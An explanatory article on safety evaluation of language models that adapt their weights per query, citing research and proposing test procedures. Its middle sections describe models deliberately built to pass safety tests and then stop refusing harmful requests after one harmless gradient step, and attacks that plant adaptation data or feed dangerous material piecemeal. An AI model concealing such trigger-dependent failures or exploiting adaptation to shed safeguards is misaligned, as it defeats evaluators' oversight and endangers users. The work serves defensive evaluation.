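# How to evaluate AI models that change their weights while in use

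## What is deployed when a model changes its weights for each query?

Test-time training is a family of methods in which an AI model keeps learning after release. Given a question, the system trains briefly, changing some of the model's weights, and then answers with the changed model. It usually discards the changes afterwards, so the original model receives the next question. Researchers first used the name for image-recognition systems that had to handle images unlike their training data. More recently, they have applied the idea to large language models, mostly to help with long documents and hard reasoning puzzles. Safety testing has developed around models that stay the same after release.

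### Weights, gradient steps and adapters

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. They start as random values, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs become useful. A snapshot is the set of weights at a given moment, and it contains whatever the model has learned by then.

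The adjustment happens in gradient steps. A language model's basic exercise is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss, a measure of error, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.1 costs 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7, so better predictions mean lower loss. The gradient, written ∇ℓ, lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

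W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Ordinary training repeats this update a very large number of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, more specialised set of data, starting from a model that already works.

Changing all the weights for one narrow purpose takes a lot of computing resources, so engineers often leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA stores two thin matrices, A (r rows, d_in columns) and B (d_out rows, r columns), and adds their product BA, times a scaling constant, to the original matrix. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes r(d_in + d_out) values instead of d_in × d_out.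 For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook.

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test the frozen snapshot and release it. According to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, evaluators run benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) on this snapshot, and everyone assumes the results hold for all its users from then on. The weights of such a model change only when a developer or customer deliberately starts a new training run. Praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights, and Transformer counts this as an advantage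 for now, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist.

### The learning rule as an operator

Test-time training puts a training run between the question and the answer. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write that run as a single function, or operator:

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

θ stands for the weights of the base model, the snapshot from which every adaptation starts. D is the adaptation data, whatever the run learns from. λ collects the settings: how many gradient steps, how large, on which layers, with which random seed. T is the procedure itself, and θ′ is the adapted variant that comes out and writes the answer. T and its settings together make up the learning rule.

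The deployed product is therefore an adapting system made up of θ, T and λ. Its adapted variants are created one at a time after release, as D arrives, and in principle there are as many of them as there are possible inputs. A test report on θ describes only one member of this family, which may never be used to answer a customer's query.

Suppose a user pastes in a forty-page contract and asks which clause covers late payment. The system starts from θ, the same weights every other user starts from, and attaches a new adapter that initially has no effect. It runs the model over the contract, computes the loss on predicting the contract's text, and takes a gradient step on the adapter. It may repeat this a few times; Antonelli and colleagues used between one and ten steps in their experiments. The model then writes its answer using the updated weights, θ′. Afterward, the system deletes the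 adapter, and the next user's question starts again from θ.

LoRA requires little copying, although descriptions of the method often begin with "copy the base model". *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes a prototype for agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) in which one frozen base model served 16 tasks at once, each with a private adapter. Separate processors trained the adapters and swapped each new version into the running system in under 100 milliseconds.

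### What a rule can learn from

The simplest update rules train the model on the prompt itself, by next-token prediction. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy language model that has no attention layers, the parts that let a model look back at earlier tokens, so it sees only the latest token. Before predicting the third token in a sequence, the toy model predicts the second from the first and takes a gradient step on its error. The weights now hold some information about the first token and so act as a memory. The full method, TTT-E2E, restores attention over about the latest 8,000 tokens and takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, or 128 steps for a 128,000-token prompt. It updates only one type of layer, in the last quarter of the network, and pairs each updated layer with a fixed one to protect what the model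 learnt before release.

Two features of TTT-E2E matter for testing. First, its developers used meta-learning, choosing starting weights that would give a low loss after the updates. In the toy, running the same updates on a model trained in the ordinary way barely beat having no memory at all. The base model was therefore designed as a starting point for updates, not for use without them. Second, the model keeps learning while it answers. Once it has written enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on its own output, so one long answer can come from several successive sets of weights. *Select-TTT* (Wu and Guo, 2026), a later paper on the same idea, scales each update by how relevant that stretch of text is to the user's question, so the same document produces different weights for different questions.

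Other rules train the model on a few supplied examples. Here D is a short list of inputs paired with their desired outputs, and the gradient steps lower the total loss over the list before the model receives the query. Antonelli and colleagues name the method of Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2025) as representative. It adapts a model to puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, where the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few demonstrations. The pairs can also come from a database search, as in earlier work by Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun (2023), who trained on texts close to the query. Anyone who can supply the pairs or plant text in the database chooses part of the training data. In experiments by Antonelli and colleagues, that was enough to make models stop refusing harmful requests.

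A learning rule can also use rewards for the model's own attempts, without correct answers. The model tries the problem several times, a scorer rates each attempt, and the gradient steps make the high-scoring attempts more probable. In the most basic form, the loss for an attempt y at a question x is −R · log p(y | x), where R is the score and p is the probability the model gives to that attempt. The scorer might be a program that runs the code the model wrote. Antonelli and colleagues cite Zuo and colleagues (2025) and Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) as examples for language models. Testing is harder with this kind of rule because the attempts are random draws, so asking the same question twice produces different adaptation data and, in general, different adapted models. The scorer is also part of the learning rule, and a poorly designed one will reward the wrong thing.

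The last group takes no gradient steps at answer time. Instead, a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the adapter directly. Khan and colleagues trained theirs beforehand on roughly 1.3 million question-and-answer examples, keeping the base model frozen and rewarding only adapters that made the right answer more likely. In use, it takes the base model's internal representation of the query and produces the two LoRA matrices in a single pass. They also had the hypernetwork output a probability distribution over adapters. The system can then draw several adapters for one question, let each adapted model answer, and take a vote, so a single reply may depend on several variants of the model. In one of their designs, each adapter is a weighted blend of reference adapters. This looks useful for testers because every possible variant is a blend from a known, finite set, but a blend of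 harmless adapters may not be harmless. They tested these methods on models with one to four billion weights.

In a more unusual version, which appeared in November 2026, OpenAI's flagship language model, GPT-6 Astra, edited the weights of another network as text. Gölge (2026) describes the work in the newsletter *Machine Learns*, summarising a post from MIT's computer science laboratory. With a Python session and up to 50 trial runs, Astra changed 131,072 weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score of a second small model hardly changed. This was a one-off edit and nobody has built it into a per-query service, but it fits the same operator, with a general-purpose language model in place of T.

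### What lasts after the answer

The operator also gives a clean way to separate two things that people often run together. With transient adapters, every query i starts from the same base:

θ′_i = T(θ, D_i; λ)

With persistent updates, each adaptation starts from the result of the one before:

θ_(i+1) = T(θ_i, D_i; λ)

In the transient case, an answer doesn't depend on what other users asked earlier. In the persistent case, the hundredth answer may depend on the 99 exchanges before it and on their order. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives an example of how easily a description can miss which model answered. Two systems each perform two updates during a run, but one answers the test question after its first update and the other after its second, so the models that answer differ even though the update counts match.

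Some systems are, for testing purposes, persistent within a task and transient between tasks. The agents in *No Time Like the Present* repeatedly update a private adapter during one long task. No other user's task uses or changes that adapter, but the updates build on each other, so earlier actions help shape the weights that produce later ones.

Retrieval and stored notes change a model's input but leave its weights θ unchanged. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software has usually saved some text in a separate database and pasted it into the prompt. Retrieval does the same with passages from a document collection or the web. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems that adapt after release into three levels: learning within one conversation, learning through an external store, and learning through changed parameters that persist across sessions. Transient adapters fit this scheme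 badly because they change the weights but don't persist. A retrieved document is ordinary context if the system puts it in the prompt, but it becomes adaptation data if the system uses it for a gradient step.

Notes and long prompts can greatly alter a model's behaviour, but the snapshot that evaluators tested still produces the answer. An investigator who has that snapshot and the full prompt has everything that shaped the answer except the random sampling and any outside tools.

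### What is in production at the end of 2026

Everyday products use chat memory, retrieval, long prompts and fixed adapters. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) explain in *RW-TTT* that all requests read the same weights in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Systems such as S-LoRA and Punica can attach a different adapter to each request, but the adapter exists beforehand and does not change while the model writes. Google's Vertex AI lets customers tune Gemini with LoRA on this pattern, according to Transformer. Image generators work similarly, and *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examines which ready-made adapters users request together.

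Some commercial products now use persistent updates, usually made in batches with a check before each release. Datawizz (2026) sells a service that retrains specialised language models on their own live traffic, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports a continual-learning feature in MVTec's factory-vision software.

As far as the public record goes, language models that change their weights for each query are still confined to research. In May 2026 Antonelli and colleagues found no dedicated service for test-time training. Researchers instead used fine-tuning services, in particular Tinker, which lets a customer set the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the number of steps. Tinker is still running. In November The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reported that its owner, Thinking Machines Lab, would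 offer a new model there first. A customer can use such a service to build a system that adapts to each query by fine-tuning an adapter, asking the question and discarding the adapter, so a product could include test-time training even if nobody sells it as a service.

Two later claims come closer, but both need caution. Cognitum One (2026) announced in November that its on-device engine "adapts locally" through what it calls MicroLoRA, but this is only a vendor's press release. Outside language models, Zero One Research's *predictlm v1 launch*, which describes a model for tabular data, says that two days before release its makers tried fine-tuning the model for every user query. It also says that a rival, TabPFN-2.5, had already turned this method into a product. If that is right, customers who work with spreadsheets and databases may have had per-query weight changes for some time.

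Much of the delay is due to cost. Providers keep language models cheap by processing many users' requests together on one shared set of weights, and giving each user private, changing weights disrupts this. Yang and colleagues tested a model of four billion weights on a single processor serving eight streams. Handling the streams one after another gave 29.5 tokens per second in total. Their scheduler labels each step with its owner, a version number and whether it reads or writes the private weights, then groups only steps of the same type. It reached 274.6 tokens per second, not counting the time to read the prompts. The labels also stop one user's adaptation from leaking into another user's answer. In *No Time Like the Present*, adaptation took 1.9 times as long as running the same 140 tasks without it, compared with 12.7 times for a naive version. These are prototypes on small models,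 but they suggest that serving cost will not hold the technique back for long. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, list other barriers, including a poor fit with existing model designs.

The large laboratories may also never need learning in the weights. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, their main research bet is on training models with millions of tasks whose results a program can check. The essay says people optimistic about that bet argue that learning in the weights may prove unnecessary. If context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, keep growing, months of experience on a job could fit inside the prompt. The essay itself expects learning on the job to be the next big breakthrough.

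The lack of a public service is only weak evidence about what providers do privately. A company could run T behind an ordinary chat interface without announcing it, and a customer who sees only the text of the replies could not tell directly.

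## Why can a test of the released weights miss what the adapted model does?

Pre-release testing only works if evaluators test the same model that people use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains how much depends on freezing the weights in the usual sequence of train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government safety institute can test a model once, and its report stays valid until the next version, because the weights stay fixed. Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, since developers publish little about how often they update a model.

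The essay is mainly about systems that keep learning from their users. For those, a report on the released weights is accurate on release day and goes out of date as updates accumulate. With transient adapters, even the first customer gets an answer from an adapted variant rather than from the weights that were tested. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on continual learning, many techniques for alignment as well as evaluation assume a single static base model. One example is the reinforcement learning that developers use to shape a model's behaviour late in training.

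A gradient step on harmless text changes a model very slightly, but the model may stop refusing dangerous requests afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proved that testing the base model cannot rule this out.

### Aligned before an update and aligned after it

The proof needs an exact meaning for "aligned". Bakman and colleagues start with a list O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a query x and an answer y that the model must not give. One pair might be a question about building a bomb together with usable instructions. The list can be infinite, and it can differ from one application to another. A model f_θ is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden answer:

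f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

This condition involves only inputs and outputs, so a black-box test, which has no access to the weights, can check it by giving the model x and examining the output. The list of inputs is too long to finish in practice, but each extra query covers a little more of it.

Post-update alignment adds a gradient step on some update set V, with step size α:

θ⁺ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

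A model is post-update aligned with respect to V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after one gradient step on V, whatever the step size. The step size can be zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so post-update alignment includes static alignment. V can be harmless, such as a single mathematics question with its answer. For an adapting system, V corresponds to the adaptation data D, and the gradient step is about the simplest possible learning rule. Bakman and colleagues regard alignment after one step as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails after one step is unlikely to stay aligned after many.

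The proof also works for a single step size fixed in advance, so it does not rely on "whatever the step size" allowing a step large enough to wreck any model.

### Same answers, different gradients

The theorem establishes that static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, and that no black-box test of the original model can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited queries. Both results hold for any non-empty O and V, harmless or not, under some technical conditions.

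The explanation is that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, while the gradient depends on the weights themselves. *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a post by one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with two tiny linear networks that both return their input. Simple numbers are enough to follow the effect by hand. Let each network have two weights and compute

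f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

In the balanced network both weights are 1, while in the lopsided network w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both networks return x for every x, so a tester cannot tell them apart by querying them.

Both networks now train on one example, with input 1 and target 0.9. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. Each network outputs 1, so the error is 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight.

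| | Balanced network | Lopsided network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output for x = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for w₁ | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Gradient for w₂ | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Weights after | 0.99, 0.99 | 9.999, 0 |
| Output for x = 1 after | 0.98 | 0 |

The balanced network moves a little towards the target. The lopsided network overshoots it and now returns 0 for every input. If 0 is the forbidden answer, both networks were statically aligned before the step, but only the balanced one is afterwards. Other pairs of weights of the form c and 1/c also compute f(x) = x, and a larger c gives a larger overshoot. With c = 20, the output after the step is about −3.

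Bakman and colleagues do the same thing with matrices. They write the network's last linear layer as a product W₂W₁ and insert an invertible matrix A next to its inverse, which gives (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁). The two cancel, so no output changes for any input, but the gradients do change. After one step of size η on V, the output at a chosen query x₀ is

f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η (x̄·x₀) W₂SW₂ᵀ − η x̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + η² (W₂W₁x̄)(x̄·x₀)

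Here x̄ is the sum of the update inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, and S is AAᵀ. S appears only in the two middle terms, as S in one and S⁻¹ in the other. In the toy example, S is a single number, 1 for the balanced network and 0.01 for the lopsided one. The output after the step is 1 − 0.01(S + 1/S) + 0.0001, which gives 0.98 for the balanced network and 0 for the lopsided one, as in the table.

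The toy model has only one hidden unit, so changing S can only lower its output from 0.98. With two or more hidden units, stretching S in the right direction can move the output up or down as far as desired. Because the output changes smoothly with S, for any chosen value, including the forbidden one, some S produces exactly that value.

To prove the second part of the theorem, suppose a black-box procedure could certify a robust network as safe after updates. The network's fragile twin gives the same answer to every query, so the procedure would wrongly certify the twin too, however many queries it used.

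The conditions are fairly mild. The model must make some error on V, since otherwise the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. The forbidden query must also overlap with the update data in a particular mathematical sense, without being processed in exactly the same direction. But the setting is more idealised than a real language model. The network outputs a single number, the loss is squared error, and only the last two layers change. The argument also uses a simple network that matches the original to a chosen precision. Bakman and colleagues say the argument extends to other smooth losses.

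For every V, the theorem shows there is a fragile twin built for that V and step size, but it doesn't show that a single twin fails after every possible update. This matters for adapting systems because V is whatever the next user supplies, so a model might stay safe after adapting to contracts and fail after adapting to something else.

A second theorem shows that in a layer with h hidden units and a wide enough input, one update can bring out up to h − 1 forbidden pairs at once that a test of the released weights would miss. The number of failures that can go undetected therefore grows with the number of spare weights, and large models have a great many.

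### A language model that fails after one harmless update

Bakman and colleagues then checked whether real language models can behave like the lopsided network. They trained altered copies of two small open models, the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to fail after an update, and kept the originals for comparison. They tested each of the four models before and after one gradient step of size 0.0001 on 32 everyday requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instruction-following examples.

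The tests covered three kinds of behaviour. For safety, the models answered three sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench, and a separate model marked each answer as safe (1) or unsafe (0). For honesty, they answered general-knowledge questions. For privacy, the researchers checked whether the models revealed facts about invented authors that they were supposed to have forgotten. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

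| Test | Original, before | Original, after | Altered, before | Altered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on AdvBench | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.085 |
| Safety on Aegis2.0 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.543 |
| Safety on HarmfulQA | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.427 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 0.062 |
| Forgotten facts revealed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Before the update, the two models had similar scores. Afterwards, the altered model gave unsafe answers to more than nine in ten AdvBench requests. With Mistral, the altered version scored higher on AdvBench before the update, at 0.948 against 0.852 for the original, so someone choosing between them on pre-release safety scores would have picked the altered one. After the update, it scored 0.044 and the original scored 0.809.

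Checking for a general loss of quality would not have caught the problem either. In the privacy experiment at this step size, the altered Llama's score on questions about real authors stayed at 0.949, and its score on world facts fell from 0.933 to 0.927.

How easily the failure is triggered depends on the update data. When the researchers used different Alpaca examples, the altered Llama's AdvBench score still fell to 0.094. With Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, it fell to 0.223. With GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell only to 0.923, so the model stayed mostly safe. But in a version trained and tested with a step ten times larger, one step on the mathematics problems triggered the failure. A second judge rated that model's AdvBench answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and the average rose from 1.03 before the step to 4.85 after it.

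At the smallest step size, 0.00001, the attempt to hide the failure did not work. The altered Llama scored just 0.54 on AdvBench before any update and 0.53 afterwards, so an ordinary safety test would have caught it. A very small step seems unable to turn a safe model unsafe, at least with the training that Bakman and colleagues used.

Otherwise the failure was robust. The version built for a step size of 0.0001 also failed at nine larger sizes, up to 0.001, and its AdvBench score never rose above 0.085. After 200 steps of further harmless training, the score had recovered only partly, to 0.185 with the original Alpaca examples and 0.317 with fresh ones. Antonelli and colleagues used one to ten steps for test-time training, well within that range. However, none of the updates used the query itself as adaptation data, so the experiment does not show how these models would behave in a system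 that trains on each user's prompt.

Bakman and colleagues measured how much a model can hide by training Llama-3.2-3B, with LoRA adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16, to memorise random sequences that it should output only after an update. The number of sequences it could hide grew roughly in line with the rank. They present this as evidence that larger models can hide more, but the experiment tested adapters of different sizes on a single model.

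### How far the argument reaches

Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. In a post, one of them describes the theorems as existence results and gives a personal view that harmless training is unlikely to produce such fragile models.

The original models support that view to some extent. One harmless step barely changed the unaltered Llama at any step size. But at the largest step size, 0.001, one step on Dolly raised the unaltered Mistral's average AdvBench rating from 1.6 to 4.2 on the scale where 5 is harmful. The paper describes Mistral's failure at that step size as degenerate, so the judge may have been rating broken text, and the 4.2 is weak evidence of harmful behavior.

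Longer harmless training does weaken ordinary models, but more gradually. *SafeTune* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a leading model on a standard instruction dataset, with no harmful examples, made it comply with harmful requests more often. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough to do serious damage, and notes that toxicity filters can't catch such data because it contains nothing toxic. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) measured the effect on guard models, which screen requests for harm. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rise was 13 percentage points on the AdvBench benchmark but about 3 on HarmBench. For test-time training itself, Antonelli and colleagues found a moderate rise in harmful answers after updates on the prompt alone, though larger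 models stayed close to their starting point.

The evidence suggests two different worries. If a company trains its own model honestly and adapts it with a few small steps, the likely problem is some weakening of its refusals, which varies by model and by test. If the weights come from someone else, deliberate concealment is also possible, and good test scores on the base model don't protect against it. The post opens with the example of a user who downloads a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, tests it thoroughly and then fine-tunes it.

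In the theorem, the fragile network gives exactly the same answers as the robust one. In the experiments, the altered language models did not match the originals exactly, so a thorough enough black-box test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues accept this in principle but reply that whoever builds such a model can also train it to pass any benchmark known in advance. Keeping the test questions secret might help, although the altered models passed the safety test without having seen its questions during training.

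Several groups have tried to make base models resistant to later training, but according to Bakman and colleagues, a 2025 study by Qi and others got around those defences with adapted attacks. Even a successful defence would not solve the testing problem, because evaluators could not confirm the model's resistance from its answers alone.

However, the theorem covers only black-box tests of the model before the update, so it rules out much less than its title suggests. Bakman and colleagues say that certification must look at the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after the update. This is easy with the two tiny networks, where an evaluator can read the weights, 10 and 0.1, or run the training step and see the output drop to 0. With billions of weights, reading them is much harder because nobody has a reliable list of what to look for, but running the update is still straightforward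 for anyone who has the learning rule.

A black-box test also works if it covers the whole adapting system. An auditor who sends a query to the finished product and reads the reply is testing the adapted variant that produced it. The test can miss the adapted model's behavior if the auditor receives only the base model, or a version of the product with adaptation turned off. Testing the whole system takes many different inputs, and if updates persist, the auditor has to repeat the tests after every update.

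Systems like TTT-E2E start from weights that their developers chose with the updates in mind, so the adapted models differ from the base model by design. There is no reason to think the difference is harmful in this case, but a good score on the base model is weaker evidence of how the system behaves in use than it would be for an ordinary chatbot.

### Safety training no longer comes last

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety training comes near the end, so little else changes the weights between then and release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on AI agents that learn in use, calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it.

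The same weights hold both a model's abilities and its refusals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay points out that nothing protects safety training from later updates, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget it. Research cited in *SafeTune* suggests that safety training is concentrated in a small number of directions in the weights, and that training on ordinary tasks tends to overwrite them. Protecting only those directions may not work, because another study cited there found that safety and capability updates can't be cleanly separated.

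Where the weights change may matter too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* found that fine-tuning guard models on harmless data mostly disturbed roughly the last 35% of the network's layers. TTT-E2E makes its updates in the last quarter. The overlap is only suggestive, since guard models do a different job and Tandon and colleagues paired each updated layer with a fixed one. It would be worth checking whether those fixed layers preserve refusals as well as knowledge.

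Safety training has the advantage of being the last change to the base model. A model with transient adapters loses that advantage on every query, because the adapter changes the weights again before the model writes its answer, and regains it when the adapter is discarded.

The post on continual learning makes a related distinction between bounded updates and unbounded ones, which can take a model arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. According to the post, the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and hard to read. An adapter made in a few steps and then deleted is clearly bounded. That is reassuring for a model with ordinary training, but a small change to the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The lopsided network's output went from 1 to 0 when its weights moved by only about 0.1 in total.

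As a safety measure, developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a system that trains on what users supply could learn it later. The post adds that a hostile user could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a complete dataset sent to a fine-tuning service. This attack works best when updates persist, because a transient adapter is gone before the next piece arrives. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the summary of the same series, describes today's models as very weak continual learners, so much of this concern is about future systems.

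One possible response is to repeat the safety training. The post suggests that a developer could give a continually learning model a small amount of character training, which teaches the model its intended values and manner, each day before putting it back into service. The post expresses cautious optimism that such training will get better at surviving later updates. For a system with persistent updates, safety training would then be the most recent training at least once a day. For a system that adapts to every query, the developer would have to add a safety step to every run of the learning rule, after the model learns from the query and before it answers. This step would increase the serving cost and become part of the learning rule, so evaluators would have to run the rule to find out whether the step worked.

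## What should be measured, and on how many adapted variants?

Evaluators cannot test every variant that a learning rule could produce, so they must test a sample. The right sample depends on which failure rate they want to estimate.

### Three failure rates for one system

Suppose an evaluator runs the learning rule once, on adaptation data D with random seed s, and then puts a set of probes to the resulting variant. A probe is a test question that played no part in the adaptation. Let p(D, s) be the share of probes that this variant fails, whether failing means giving a harmful answer, a wrong one or an invented fact. Across all the runs that users could trigger, p takes many values, and these numbers describe different parts of the spread:

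average failure rate = mean of p(D, s) over users' queries and over seeds

bad-variant share = fraction of runs in which p(D, s) exceeds a limit c

worst case = largest p(D, s) that any permitted D and s can produce

The average can hide a serious problem. If 99 variants in 100 fail 1% of their probes and the remaining one fails 80%, the average is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 80%, or 1.8%. Quite different systems share that average:

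| System | Average failure rate | Variants that fail more than half their probes | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant fails 1.8% of probes | 1.8% | None | 1.8% |
| One variant in 100 fails 80%, the rest 1% | 1.8% | 1 in 100 | 80% |
| One variant in 1,000 fails every probe, the rest 1.7% | 1.8% | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

How much this matters depends on what the product does with each variant. If a variant writes one answer and is then discarded, the expected number of bad answers depends only on the average, and the three systems would do about equally badly. But an agent may keep a private adapter through a long task, as in the *No Time Like the Present* prototype, and a bad variant could then make hundreds of decisions in a row. A user who happens to find a document that produces a bad variant can also submit it again. One advantage of clustered failures is that developers can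 look for what the bad runs have in common.

Evaluators should choose the limit c before they see any results. The second system in the table has a bad-variant share of 1% with c at 50% and 0% with c at 90%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing a system after every adaptation would be ideal but is infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. They suggest estimating the probability that typical inputs lead to undesirable behaviour, which corresponds to the bad-variant share. They also ask how easily an adversary could make a well-behaved system behave undesirably, which is closer to the worst case. Each test in their scheme returns a profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do, so p would be a list of scores, such as one for refusals and one for accuracy.

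### Judging a variant and judging the rule

Statisticians distinguish between judging one trained model and judging the procedure that trained it. Luo and Barber (2024) point out in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that researchers often blur the two. For example, a paper might claim that logistic regression, a standard prediction method, works well on some problem based on the score of one model fitted to one dataset. That score shows how the fitted model will do on new cases, but not how logistic regression would do after training on a different dataset of the same size.

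In their notation, an algorithm A trains on n examples and returns a fitted model f. The risk of the model, R(f), is its expected loss on a new case, with f held fixed. The risk of the algorithm averages this over the random choice of training examples and the random seed:

R_n(A) = E[R(f)]

For an adapting system, f is one adapted variant and A is the learning rule applied to the base model. If the loss is 1 for a failed probe and 0 otherwise, R(f) is that variant's failure rate and R_n(A) is the average failure rate across variants.

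Estimating R(f) requires only questions that the model did not train on. Ten thousand such questions will estimate one variant's failure rate very precisely but give almost no information about the variant that the next user gets.

Estimating R_n(A) can take far more data. Luo and Barber consider any black-box test of an algorithm, meaning one that can run the algorithm any number of times, on real or invented data, without analysing its code. They require a guarantee: if the algorithm's true risk is at or above a tolerance τ, the test may wrongly pass it with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the data. With N real examples available, the probability that such a test passes a good algorithm is at most

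α × (1 + (τ − R) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n)

Here R is the algorithm's true risk and R_max is the highest risk any model could have. (The exact version adjusts τ slightly, by an amount that shrinks as N grows.) The exponent N/n is roughly the number of separate training sets that the data can fill. Suppose the data can fill only one, the task is a yes-or-no prediction, τ is 0.5 and α is 5%. The test then only has to show that the algorithm beats a coin toss, yet even a perfect algorithm passes about 10% of the time.

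The problem is roughly that an algorithm could behave well on every training set the tester can assemble from the available data and badly on fresh ones. Reusing the data cleverly hardly helps. Luo and Barber show that when the datasets are large, a very simple test comes close to the limit of what any test can do. The tester splits the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains on n of them, tests on the remaining one, and counts the failures. Assuming that the algorithm is stable, so that changing one training example changes the result only a little, doesn't help either, unless the stability is so strong that all the fitted models have nearly the same risk. In that case, testing one model is enough.

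Testing many adapted variants can be feasible because n, the number of examples each variant trains on, is often tiny. A system that trains only on the user's prompt uses one example per run, so a log of a few thousand real queries holds a few thousand separate training sets. The amount of data needed rises with n. To rule out an average failure rate of 1% or more, with α at 5%, an evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If each run trains on ten supplied examples and faces one probe, that takes 3,289 real examples, compared with 299 probes to test one fitted variant to the same standard. If updates persist, n becomes the whole update history, and 299 histories of 1,000 updates, with one probe per history, would take about 299,000 examples.

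Luo and Barber also point out that when the loss has no upper limit, no black-box test with this guarantee does better than guessing. Evaluators therefore need a capped score, such as pass or fail, which can't fully reflect a rare failure that does enormous damage. They also note that no finite number of runs can establish the largest loss that one extra training example could cause, because each candidate example needs its own training run. Evaluators can show that bad variants are rare by sampling at random, but they need a deliberate search to look for the worst one.

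### A test procedure

To chart how a learning system changes, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose suspending its learning at regular intervals and running capability tests and red-teaming on the frozen state. The same idea works for transient adapters, with each adaptation treated as a short history of its own:

1. Fix the base model, the learning rule with all its settings, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Use the values that the product uses.
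2. Sort users' queries by type and draw a random sample from each. The types might include long documents, code, mathematics, medical questions and requests that the model should refuse. Rare but worrying types need extra queries, and the evaluator then gives those less weight when calculating the average.
3. Start from the clean base model and run the learning rule on one query with a fresh random seed.
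4. Suspend learning, so that the test itself cannot change the variant.
5. Put the probes to the variant, each in a new conversation, and ask it the original query as well. Collect several answers to each.
6. Discard the adapter and confirm, with a few fixed questions, that the base model answers as it did before.
7. Repeat with other seeds and other numbers of gradient steps, changing one setting at a time.
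8. Put the same queries and probes to the unadapted base model, with the same judge and the same number of answers.

Step 4 guards against a problem that *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes. If evaluators run the same tests repeatedly on a model that is still learning, it can learn from the test questions and may overfit to them. However, a system like TTT-E2E keeps training on its own output while it answers, so it behaves slightly differently when frozen for testing than when deployed. Evaluators can reduce this difference by freezing the system at several points, for example after 1, 32 and 128 gradient steps on a long document, and testing each state.

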